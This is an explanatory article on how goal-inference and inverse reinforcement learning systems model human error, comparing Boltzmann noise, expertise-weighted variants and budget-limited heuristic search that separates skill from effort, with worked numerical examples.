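# Skill and Effort in Models of Human Error for Goal Inference

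## What must a system assume about human error to infer a person's goal?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where she was going. She may have finished an errand nobody saw, such as posting a letter, and set off on the next one. Or she may still be heading for the same place and just moving erratically. An observer has very little evidence for choosing among these explanations. The third needs particular care, because an observer who assumes error too freely can reconcile any behaviour with any goal.

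Engineers want machines to make the same inference, including robots that work beside people, software assistants, and AI systems that learn human preferences by watching what people do. Each system must assume something about how people make mistakes. Many simply treat error as a single amount of random noise. Some researchers think a system should at least distinguish people who reason poorly from those who put little effort into reasoning.

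### Running a plan backwards

Computer scientists usually describe step-by-step action with a Markov decision process, which consists of states (ways the world can be), actions (what the agent can do in each state), a rule for how actions change the state, and rewards or costs for acting. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, the state consists of the positions of the agent, the obstacles and the objects the agent might want. The agent can stay put or move in one of eight directions. Staying put or taking a straight step costs 1 unit, a diagonal step costs √2, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. A goal here is a state of the world that the agent wants to bring about. A plan is a course of action for reaching the goal, and the optimal plan has the lowest expected cost from wherever the agent is.

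Golf fits the same description. The state covers the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every stroke adds 1 to the total the player tries to minimize. A restaurant kitchen also fits, and it shows why inferring a goal is hard. A head chef who sends a cook for two eggs may be making a frittata or a soufflé. Goal inference reverses planning by working from actions back to a goal, and many goals can lead to the same action.

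The standard tool for reasoning backwards is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The upright bar means "given" and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. P(goal), the prior, is how likely each goal seemed before the person acted. P(goal | actions), the posterior, is how likely it seems afterwards. P(actions | goal) is the human model, the assumed rule that turns a person's goal and situation into probabilities of actions, and it contains all the assumptions about error.

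A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the inferred goal depends on the assumption about error. Someone in an unfamiliar building wants to reach either room A or room B, and an observer considers the two equally likely. At a junction the person turns left. Left is one of two sensible routes to B, so a person heading for B takes it with probability 0.4. It is a wrong turn for A, because the corridor points straight at the room but ends in a wall. A flawless planner heading for A would foresee the wall and turn left only by a slip, with probability 0.1. A short-sighted planner heading for A, who considers only the first stretch of corridor, turns left with probability 0.6.

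An observer who assumes flawless planning gives A a posterior of

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.2

and an observer who assumes short-sighted planning gives it

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

The two observers favour different goals even though they saw the same turn, started from the same prior and applied the same rule. An observer who considered both kinds of planner equally likely would use the average of 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.35, and reach a posterior of about 0.47.

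More data does not necessarily bring the observers closer to agreement. Suppose the person makes three such turns at three such junctions, each independent of the others given the goal and the way of planning. The observer who assumes flawless planning now gives A a probability of about 0.015, and the observer who assumes short-sightedness gives it about 0.77. If an observer's model of the person is systematically wrong, further observations can make that observer more confident in the wrong goal.

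Inverse reinforcement learning is the main body of machine-learning research on this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a given reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from behaviour, given an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. A goal is a simple case of a reward function, with reward only in the desired state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for "observed, optimal behavior". Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define it more broadly for any agent's observed behaviour or policy (its rule for choosing actions), omitting the word "optimal".

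A system that infers a person's goal must assume something about error, even if its description never uses the word. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common assumptions: that people act optimally, that they act optimally with a particular kind of noise, and that they trade reward against keeping their behaviour random. They point out that real human behaviour relates to preferences in a much more complicated way than any of these. A model that doesn't match how the person really behaves is called misspecified. For example, an observer's model is misspecified if it assumes flawless planning and the person is short-sighted. Bayes' rule cannot correct this if the model never included short-sighted planners among the possibilities.

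Cognitive scientists tend to approach the problem through Bayesian inverse planning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, whereas inverse planning treats the behaviour as the output of a planner that may have limits. Once the planner is part of the model, its limits can be inferred too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in what people attend to. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) infer how many steps ahead a planner looks and how much it can hold in working memory. They note that some environments readily reveal such differences, while in others the behaviour stays ambiguous.

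### Two ways to fall short

Short-sightedness in the corridor could have more than one cause, and two terms from planning research help to distinguish them. Search is thinking through what would happen, such as "if I go left I reach the stairs, and from the stairs I can get to the second floor." Nobody can follow every branch, so a searcher uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how good a situation is, to decide which branches to explore. A visitor looking for a cathedral might use the heuristic that streets nearer the spire are better, which can fail when there is a river in the way. A resident uses a better one, that streets nearer the bridge are better, and hardly needs to search. But the visitor can make up for the crude heuristic by tracing a dozen routes on a map before setting off.

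In a forum comment, Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a researcher at MIT, proposed modelling these two shortfalls separately. The comment was on adamShimi's *Focus* (2020), a post about what it means for a system to have goals. The post objected to tying goal-directedness to success, because the Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to the stronger AlphaZero but would still be trying to win. It proposed measuring "focus" instead, meaning how close a system's behaviour is to what reinforcement learning on the goal could have produced, even with few resources and poor results.

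Zhi-Xuan replied with a more concrete model, in which the agent runs a search guided by a heuristic, under a limited computational budget. If the budget runs out before the search reaches the goal, the agent heads for the most promising situation it has found. This partial plan makes progress if the heuristic is good, but may lead somewhere useless if it is poor. Zhi-Xuan wrote that separating the heuristic from the budget gives at least two notions of how an agent can be limited, "roughly corresponding to competence vs. effort". An agent may be very good at search but put little effort into it, or be bad at search but search long enough to get the right answer anyway.

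*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a boundedly rational agent in a maze of locked doors and single-use keys. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to the gem it wants. It has failed to see that it should have collected two other keys first, and the gem is now out of reach. An observer who assumes that agents plan perfectly has no good explanation for this, except that the agent wanted something else.

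Competence, or skill, is how good a decision an agent reaches for a given amount of thinking. Effort is how much thinking, in time, attention or search, the agent puts into a decision. A poor decision may result from low competence or little effort, and an observer often can't tell which from the decision alone.

In *Humans*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths (2019) estimates that Garry Kasparov considered perhaps three moves per second, while the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, considered something like 100,000. The figures are rough, but Kasparov could only have competed by being far better at choosing which moves to consider.

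The same example shows why "roughly" belongs in Zhi-Xuan's sentence. It is unclear whether Deep Blue was making more effort than Kasparov or was just faster. "Skill" and "effort" each have several senses, and people switch between them.

Competence can mean knowledge, accuracy or speed. One reply to the post asked "Competence, or knowledge?" about a player who has never learned the rules. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, described a person who wants sweet things, tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. That person planned well but didn't know how the fruit would taste. An accurate player's snap judgement of a position usually agrees with its true value. Whether speed counts as competence under the definition above depends on how an "amount of thinking" is measured. If it is measured in minutes, a faster thinker gets more done in the same amount and so is more competent. If it is measured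 in situations examined, speed doesn't matter, and competence depends only on which situations the player examines and how well they judge them.

The amount of effort also depends on the unit used to measure it. Someone who examines 10 situations a second for 30 seconds and someone who examines 30 a second for 10 seconds both examine 300. They made the same effort measured in situations examined, but the first made three times as much measured in time. Effort can mean motivation as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their search budget in terms of the "persistence" of a planner who may give up after each situation it examines, which sounds like willingness. But the model draws the budget at random, and a low draw could represent fatigue, a deadline or indifference. The difference matters for goal inference because indifference, unlike a deadline, is evidence about how much the person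 wants the goal.

Researchers can choose from three main families of human model. Boltzmann noise represents all error with one number, the inverse temperature β, and makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value. Budget-limited heuristic search attributes error to planning, with separate settings for the quality of the heuristic and the number of situations the agent examines. In resource-rational analysis, the agent chooses how much and what kind of thinking to do, so an apparent mistake may be the best use of limited resources.

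### Failure as evidence

The choice matters most in value learning, the attempt to have AI systems learn what people want from evidence instead of giving them a fixed objective. Much of that evidence is behaviour, which often fails to achieve what the person wanted. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player whose move leads inevitably to defeat. A machine that assumed perfect rationality "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose". Russell had made the same point on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) about Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo because he could not calculate the winning moves. Griffiths extends the point to humanity as a whole, since people's failure to find a cure for cancer does not mean they are uninterested in one.

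People seem to understand from an early age that someone whose plan fails may have wanted a different outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which 18-month-old infants offered to help an adult after watching the adult's plan fail. A machine that assumed the adult wanted the outcome of the failed plan would not recognize that the adult needed help, and might assist with the wrong thing.

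A system must assume something about how people err before it can infer their goals. Russell grants on the podcast that Kasparov could, logically, have wanted to lose every game and been so bad at pursuing that goal that he kept playing the best moves by mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat this kind of ambiguity as a practical problem for anyone inferring rewards from an agent of unknown rationality. Russell is less worried, and proposes assuming what he calls minimal rationality, which means that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under this assumption, a player who can checkmate in one move but always resigns instead does not, in any useful sense, want to win.

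That assumption helps a good deal in easy cases. It helps much less with the losing move in a difficult position, where the right choice was not obvious. There, the observer needs some idea of what this player was likely to see after thinking for this long. Models include competence and effort to try to estimate that.

Skill and effort do not account for every human error. Russell also lists weakness of will and emotion among the ways people depart from their own preferences. In the discussion after Griffiths's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that limited calculation does not explain why people eat too much sugar and fat when they know it is bad for them. Griffiths agreed that limited resources do not explain every lapse. An observer that models only skill and effort would have to treat such overeating as a planning mistake or conclude that the person does not care about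 their health.

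## What does Boltzmann noise assume about mistakes?

An observer with no theory of why people err can still assume that they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The Boltzmann model turns this assumption into a formula:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a person in state s takes action a. Q(s, a) is the value of that action, including any later gains the person can expect from it. The inverse temperature β controls how closely choices follow value.

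Suppose a building has two exits, one worth 10 to the person leaving and the other worth 8, and β is 0.5. The person takes the better exit with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴), or about 73%. If β were 0, the probability would be 50%, and if β were 2, it would be 98%. For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference in value, so exits worth 110 and 108 also give 73%. Doubling every value and halving β doesn't change the probability either, so exits worth 20 and 16 with a β of 0.25 give the same result. An observer therefore has to fix either β or the scale of the values before inferring the other.

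### Where the formula comes from

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) describes the Boltzmann model as popular in psychology, economics and reinforcement learning. The model goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength. Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. Making strength an exponential function of value gives the Boltzmann formula. Oddly, if the builders add a third exit worth 8 right beside the one already worth 8, the chance of taking the best exit falls from 73% to 58%, although nobody has gained a reason to avoid it.

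When there are only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (Q(A) − Q(B))))

This pairwise form is the standard preference model for training language models from human comparisons. People pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns scores that make their picks likely. As Jacob, Gupta and Andreas note in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), researchers have used the same formula for whole routes and for the corrections people give a machine. The formula's assumptions about mistakes therefore apply well beyond navigation.

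Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning reached the formula by another route. They describe behaviour by its features, such as how much time a driver spends in each lane, and look for a policy that produces the same averages. Many policies usually do. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the most random of them, so that the observer does not credit the person with preferences the data do not support. With β set to 1 and no discounting of future rewards, the resulting policy satisfies three equations:

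Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state that follows it. V behaves like a slightly generous maximum. A junction leading to exits worth 10 and 8 has a V of about 10.13, a little more than the better exit, because the method gives some credit for having alternatives. The randomness comes from the observer's caution about what the data establish. The derivation offers no account of why a person takes a wrong turn.

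Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, do offer one. An antelope that considered every possible escape route would be eaten before it had finished, so a sensible decision-maker weighs the benefit of a better choice against the cost of working it out. Their decision-maker starts with default probabilities p₀ and pays to move away from them. They assume that the cost of reaching an outcome depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable outcomes cost more to reach. These assumptions force the cost to be logarithmic. The decision-maker then chooses the probabilities p that maximize

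Σ p(a) · Q(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / p₀(a))

and the solution is p(a) ∝ p₀(a) · exp(β · Q(a)), which is the Boltzmann formula with a starting bias. The price of each unit of information is 1/β, so a high β means that thinking is cheap.

At a β of 0.5, the penalty is 2 per unit. Someone who picks between the two exits at random earns 9 on average and has no penalty. Someone who always takes the better exit earns 10, but a penalty of about 1.39 leaves 8.61. Taking the better exit 73% of the time earns 9.46 on average, and a penalty of 0.22 leaves 9.24, the most that any split can leave.

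The amount of information in this model resembles effort, but the penalty per unit may be high because the person is slow at thinking, tired or short of time, and the model doesn't distinguish between these. The total penalty also depends only on how far the final probabilities move from the starting ones, so two decisions that end in the same 73% get the same penalty, even if one took a glance and the other took an hour with a map.

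### An exit that is hard to find

Now suppose someone puts up a partition, and people must go through an unmarked door to reach the better exit. The walk is no longer than before, so the value of heading that way has not changed, and the formula still predicts that 73% of people will take it.

If only 27% of people now find the better exit, an observer who keeps β at 0.5 and works backwards calculates a difference in value of log(0.27/0.73) / 0.5, or about −2. The observer concludes that this exit is worth 2 less than the other, when it is worth 2 more.

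Letting β vary does not help, because when the observer knows the true values, every positive β gives the better exit a probability above 50%, and only a negative β gives it 27%. Ortega and Braun consider negative values, which describe an "anti-rational" agent that favours bad outcomes, but nobody in this building wants the worse exit. If an observer watches equal numbers of people before and after the change and fits one model to all of them, the observer will find both exits chosen equally often and conclude that people either do not care which exit they use or choose at random.

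The default probabilities in Ortega and Braun's version can represent the partition's effect. If people start with a 12% chance of heading for the hidden exit, a β of 0.5 raises that chance to 27%. But the observer would need a way to learn the 12%. The usual Boltzmann model has no term for default probabilities, so it in effect treats every action as equally likely at the start.

Jacob and colleagues make the same criticism with a maze containing a blue star and an orange star. An agent that can easily reach both goes to the orange one. When a route to the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. A Boltzmann model cannot explain the switch, because its probabilities depend on the true value of each action and not on how hard that value is to estimate. Their own model infers how much an agent searches.

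The formula in effect assumes that people already know the value of every option and make mistakes only when choosing. In most planning, working out the values is the hard part. A chess player may lose a queen to an obvious reply or to a combination seven moves deep. If the two errors do equal damage, the Boltzmann model assigns them the same probability.

### Reading β as expertise

Some roboticists have nevertheless used this noise parameter to measure skill. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own objective, and measure it by how random a person's choices are. Their method infers the person's expertise and preferences together.

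They tested it on simulated people steering a mobile robot across maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Each simulated person weighted these rules differently and steered with high, medium or low expertise. The robot saw 20 journeys in each of 300 trials. When it assumed the wrong level of expertise, its regret (the gap in value between following the inferred preferences and following the true ones) was about 100 times larger than when it inferred expertise and preferences together. About five journeys were enough to place most people in the right expertise group, while good estimates of preferences took about 15.

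An observer who uses the Boltzmann model should estimate β carefully. But the simulated people in the experiment followed the kind of maximum-entropy policy that the robot assumed, so the experiment could not show whether β measures expertise in people whose errors come from planning. Because β combines skill and effort into overall reliability, defining expertise as β means that an expert in a hurry and a careful novice might have the same expertise, and the same person would lose expertise under time pressure.

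### Adding skill without adding search

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets a person's reliability vary from place to place by replacing the constant β with a function of the state, β(s). For the hidden exit, an observer could set β(s) near zero at the partition. This improves the prediction, but the model still expects half the people to find the door, and only 27% do. Lowering β makes choices more random, but the partition leads most people to make the same wrong choice.

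Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, had already let reliability depend on both the person and the situation. They wanted a machine to learn a task from a crowd of demonstrators without knowing who was good at it. Each state has a list of numbers for the skills it requires, and each demonstrator has a matching list for how good they are at those skills. The method multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Writing κ for this expertise score and π* for the expert's policy, the demonstrator's policy is

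π(a | s) = κ · π*(a | s) + (1 − κ) / (number of actions)

This model mixes expert and random choice, with no exponential. A demonstrator with a κ of 1 acts like the expert, and one with a κ of 0 picks at random. For tasks with continuous movements, lower expertise spreads the actions more widely around the expert's.

The method averaged 66.4% success across different mixtures of human demonstrations on a task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a rod, compared with 61.6% for the best competing method. Beliaev and colleagues also applied it to chess endgames with only kings and pawns, grouping players into five bands by rating. The estimated expertise rose with every band, from 0.921 for the weakest players to 0.933 for the strongest. The method had access to neither the ratings nor the rules of chess, so this ordering is good evidence that the estimates reflect something about the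 players' ability.

There is less evidence that expertise varies with the situation. In both of these experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator or band a single level of expertise, because letting it vary between states had not improved performance. Letting it vary did help in a simulated test with three consecutive tasks and three demonstrators, each expert at one task. When the demonstrators acted well only 10% of the time outside their speciality, the learned policy scored 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the best demonstrator.

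κ comes closer to skill than a constant β does, since it can represent a person who washes dishes well and vacuums badly. It still records only how often someone acts like an expert, and a strong player in a one-minute game would score lower than in a long one. The method also learns what experts do from the same crowd. If nearly everyone misses the hidden exit, it will conclude that experts use the other one.

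Beliaev and Pedarsani added a second kind of error. In their model each demonstrator i has a biased idea of the reward as well as some imprecision in choosing:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ · Q(s, a; r + εᵢ))

The reward r is common to all demonstrators, εᵢ is each demonstrator's bias, and Q is the value of the action under the biased reward. The method estimates r, εᵢ and βᵢ together. It adjusts each demonstrator's εᵢ until the model's behaviour matches theirs, and adjusts r to match the whole group, giving more weight to precise demonstrators. If the model does better than a demonstrator under the reward estimated for that demonstrator, the method lowers βᵢ.

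In a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, the new method learned policies that performed on average 30.3% better than those from ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It helped most when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, meaning consistently wrong. In one example, they visited a corner of the grid more often than its reward justified. The ordinary method overestimated that corner's reward, and the new method removed most of the error. On two Atari games, using demonstrations from both a trained program and people, the new method scored 17% higher than a standard inverse reinforcement learning method and 41% higher than the 2022 method.

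Beliaev and Pedarsani checked only in the grid world whether the method recovered the right reward, and the demonstrators there made errors of exactly the form the model assumes. They give no guarantee that the method will recover the right reward. The data would fit equally well if the common reward were zero and each person's bias explained everything they did, so the practical version of the method penalizes large biases.

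The bias εᵢ can reproduce the choices of someone who misses the hidden exit. A person who undervalues the better exit by 4 sees it as worth 6, compared with 8 for the other exit, and takes it 27% of the time. If only that person misses it, the model can still estimate the common reward accurately from the other demonstrators. If everyone misses it, subtracting 4 from that exit's common reward fits their choices equally well, and the penalty on biases favors that explanation, so the method relies on different people making different mistakes.

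εᵢ could be read as a measure of skill, since a stable misjudgement of value is a kind of incompetence. But εᵢ stays the same however long the person thinks, whereas someone with a poor first impression of a route can correct it by studying a map. εᵢ may also not reflect an error at all. If one demonstrator likes the corner of the grid, the model treats that preference as a bias, which is a serious fault in a system meant to find out what that person wants.

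### Bad plans and clumsy execution

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* divides error by the stage at which it occurs. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as sorting blocks into bowls, and has to work out the intention behind them. A vision-language model proposes possible intentions as short programs, and a planner scores each one by how rational it would make the demonstration. The score treats behaviour as a choice of strategy (an ordered list of steps, such as which object to pick up first) followed by a choice of movements to carry it out. Each choice has its own inverse temperature:

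P(movements | strategy) ∝ q(movements) · exp(−β_traj · cost)

P(strategy) ∝ exp(−β_plan · F)

Here q is the planner's own distribution over movements that it might try, and any movement that fails to carry out the strategy gets probability zero. F is the "free energy" of the strategy, which *Rational Inverse Reasoning* defines as

F = −(1/β_traj) · log(average of exp(−β_traj · cost) over the planner's attempts, counting failed attempts as zero)

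A strategy has a low F if the planner has many low-effort ways to carry it out, and a high F if it works only with a single lucky grasp, even if that grasp would take very little effort.

Unlike the plain formula, this one lets difficulty affect the choice. Suppose the two exits are strategies that differ by 2 in cost, with a β_plan of 0.5 and a β_traj of 1. If all the planner's attempts succeed, the model gives the better exit a probability of 73%. If only about 1 in 55 attempts at the better exit succeeds, its F rises by 4 and its probability falls to 27%. However, this is difficulty for the planner. A motion planner has trouble with awkward grasps and cluttered shelves, but may have none with an unmarked door that is in its map.

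In simulated tests of spatial tasks, the robot performed 58.9% of new instances correctly after three demonstrations, compared with 22.4% for a version that relied on the vision-language model without the rationality score. Across four tasks reconstructed from a real robot's surroundings, the figures were 57% and 10%. Scoring explanations by rationality clearly helps, but the comparison removes the whole score, so it doesn't show whether using two temperatures instead of one contributed to the gain.

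The two temperatures can separate a poor plan from unsteady hands. Neither corresponds to effort or planning skill, since someone may choose a bad strategy through poor judgement or because they didn't stop to think. The model also gives no weight to an intention that the person never achieves in the demonstration. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then moves away without putting it down, the robot will never infer that they wanted it on the coaster. The model can infer the goal of someone who puts the mug in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake, but not that of the maze-walker who uses up a key and ends up locked out.

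### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann model also assumes that each mistake is independent of earlier ones. Given the current state and a known reward, its predictions do not depend on what the person did before. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the person just wants to get to work, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day.

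Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of separate routes:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the total reward that a person who follows policy π can expect. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person has one policy and keeps to it. After watching someone take route A for four days, the observer gives more weight to policies that include route A and predicts that the person will take it on the fifth day.

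Habit also affects how much an observer should learn about a person's goal from repeated behavior. Suppose the observer thinks someone is equally likely to prefer route A or route B, and that they have a 73% chance of choosing the route they prefer. If the person makes a fresh choice each day, four days on route A raise the probability that they prefer it from 50% to 98%. If they chose once and then followed the same route out of habit, the four days reflect only one choice and the probability rises only to 73%, so an observer who ignores habit will be far too confident.

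Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative game about cooking and delivering soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. Their model did nearly as well as one trained on a separate set of human games, although its only human data came from the game in progress, which lasted about three minutes.

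The ordinary model failed partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, and a model can score well just by predicting inactivity. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the ordinary model predicted better, though still worse than the other two models.

They argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known will not find the right reward when it is unknown. This claim is too strong, because a model can predict individual moves badly and still rank the true goal first. Whether their own model infers rewards better is a question they left to later work.

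The policy distribution captures consistency, which could come from low skill, low effort or neither. Laidlaw and Dragan mention bias, muscle memory and limited computation as possible causes, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. In the building with the partition, the model would soon predict the worse exit for a person who always uses it, without inferring that they like it. It would still predict the better exit for a newcomer, because nothing in the formula represents how hard the door is to find.

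### Why people keep using the simple model

Boltzmann noise still has advantages. It describes error with one number, so an observer can fit it to very little data. When reward is a weighted sum of features, the pairwise form is ordinary logistic regression, so fitting it is fast and well understood. Boltzmann noise also gives every action some probability, so a single slip never rules out the true goal, whereas it can in a model that gives failed attempts no weight. The richer models need more computation. To make predictions with the policy distribution, Laidlaw and Dragan had to train a neural network to represent a wide range of policies, sample 50,000 of them and train another network on the results.

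The simple model also works in unfamiliar settings. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a system which imitates human behaviour needs a lot of data from the setting where it will be used, and may fail elsewhere. A Boltzmann model needs only the reward and a description of the new setting. Robots have used it to help people reach goals the robots did not know in advance, using only data they observed during the task. This works when people act close to optimally, as they often do in simple tasks.

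Boltzmann noise may also predict well because hard choices are often unimportant. Two exits worth 10 and 9.9 are difficult to tell apart, and the formula gives the better one a probability of only 51%. A person who struggles with that choice will look just like a person who chooses noisily, and confusing the two does an observer little harm. The model goes wrong when a choice is both difficult and important, as when a chess player misses a deep combination.

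## How does a search model separate skill from effort?

A model can account for how hard a choice is by simulating the thinking behind it. The simulated agent works out the value of its options as it searches, stops after a while and acts on what it has found, so it makes more mistakes when a good plan is hard to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built such an agent with separate settings for how well it searches (skill) and how long it searches (effort).

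### How the agent plans

The agent first settles how much it will think. It draws a search budget η, the number of states it will examine before it stops, from a negative binomial distribution. This distribution describes a planner who keeps tossing a weighted coin. With probability q the toss allows the planner to examine another state. Otherwise it counts as a failure, and the planner stops at failure number r. The chance of examining exactly n states is

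P(η = n) = C(n + r − 1, n) · qⁿ · (1 − q)ʳ

where C(n + r − 1, n) is the number of orders in which the successes and failures can come. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used an r of 2 and a q of 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. Individual draws vary a lot. The likeliest budgets are 18 and 19, about one draw in eight gives 10 or fewer, and about one in thirty gives more than 100. With an r of 1, the likeliest budget would be zero. Values above 1 put the peak in the middle, on the reasoning that very short plans are unhelpful and very long ones are costly to make.

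The agent then spends its budget on a version of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of states that it knows how to reach but has not yet examined, and scores each one by

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to state s from where the agent is now, and h(s) is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. Ordinary A* examines the state with the lowest score, adds its neighbours to the list and repeats. The agent's version is less reliable and picks the next state at random, with

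P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

where γ is the search noise. At the usual setting of 0.1, the agent is about 22,000 times less likely to pick a state if its score is worse by 1, so the search almost always follows the heuristic. At a γ of 1, it is only about 2.7 times less likely.

The search ends when it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. If the budget runs out first, the agent adopts the route to the last state it examined as a partial plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) states this rule most clearly. The agent follows the plan without searching further. When the plan runs out, or the agent reaches a state the plan does not cover, it draws a new budget and searches again.

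The formula for choosing what to examine looks like the Boltzmann formula with 1/γ in place of β. But the randomness affects the order in which the agent examines things, and once it has a plan, its next action is certain.

### Four agents in a corridor

A made-up example shows how the heuristic and the budget interact. An agent stands on square 0 of a corridor and wants a gem on square −3. A locked door blocks square −2, and its key is on square 3, at the far end. Each step costs 1, and the agent picks up the key by stepping on it. The best plan takes three steps right and then six steps left, for a total cost of 9. Suppose γ is so close to zero that the agent always examines the state with the lowest score.

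A simple heuristic is the distance to the gem, ignoring the door. After examining square 0, the agent can examine square −1, with a score of 1 + 2 = 3, or square 1, with a score of 1 + 4 = 5. It chooses −1. The door blocks further search that way, so the agent next examines squares 1, 2 and 3. With a budget of 2, the last state examined is square −1, so the agent walks up to the locked door. With a budget of 5, the last is the square with the key, so the agent goes there.

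A better heuristic includes the trip to fetch the key. It estimates 8 remaining steps from square 1 and 10 from square −1, so their scores are 9 and 11. An agent using this heuristic searches to the right first and moves in the correct direction even with a budget of 2.

| Heuristic | Budget of 2 | Budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the door | Examines 0, −1; walks to the door | Examines 0, −1, 1, 2, 3; walks to the key |
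| Counts the trip for the key | Examines 0, 1; heads towards the key | Examines 0, 1, 2, 3, then 2 again with the key in hand; fetches the key and starts back |

Only the agent with both the poor heuristic and the small budget goes to the door. Either a better heuristic or a larger budget would have prevented the mistake.

How much extra thinking it takes to make up for a poor heuristic depends on the problem. In this corridor, the agent has to examine five states to find the key with the poor heuristic and four with the better one. If the door were on square −20 with the gem just behind it, the agent would still need to examine only four with the better heuristic, but it would need to examine 23 with the poor one, because it would first examine all 19 squares on the way to the door.

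It also depends on a detail of the stopping rule. In the forum comment under adamShimi's post, Zhi-Xuan described the agent as heading for a promising state found during the search. The last state examined will usually be promising if the heuristic is informative and the noise is low, but in the corridor it isn't. The poor heuristic rates square −1 as better than the square with the key. Finding the gem takes a budget of 11. With any smaller budget, including 5, an agent that headed for the best-looking square other than its starting point would walk to the door, so extra effort wouldn't help it until the budget reached 11.

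### What happens at the door

An agent that reaches the door has to plan again, and in the search model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues it keeps nothing from its earlier search. Suppose the agent that ignores doors always has a budget of 2. At square −1 it examines −1 and 0, so it walks back to 0. There it examines 0 and −1, so it returns to the door and repeats this loop forever.

Drawing a new budget each time breaks the cycle. Until this agent has the key, it needs a budget of at least 5 to reach the key from any position. With r at 2, a single draw is large enough 97% of the time if q is 0.95, 66% of the time if q is 0.8, and 11% of the time if q is 0.5. The agent with q at 0.5 will probably pace up and down for some time before it fetches the key.

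Most people would remember that the door was locked. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that models people as having a similar kind of memory. The system infers a person's goal from their actions and spoken instructions so that it can help them. It models the person's planning as real-time heuristic search, which keeps the cost estimates from earlier searches to guide later ones. In the corridor, such an agent would raise its cost estimates for the squares near the door until the key looked more attractive, even with a small budget. This complicates the division between skill and effort, because the agent's earlier thinking has improved the heuristic it uses now.

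The 2024 system, however, uses the search to estimate costs quickly, not to represent differences in skill or effort. It represents human error by applying a Boltzmann formula with a single β to those estimates. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also applies one Boltzmann parameter to estimated plan costs. The 2020 model therefore separates skill from effort more clearly than some later work.

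### Sorting the settings

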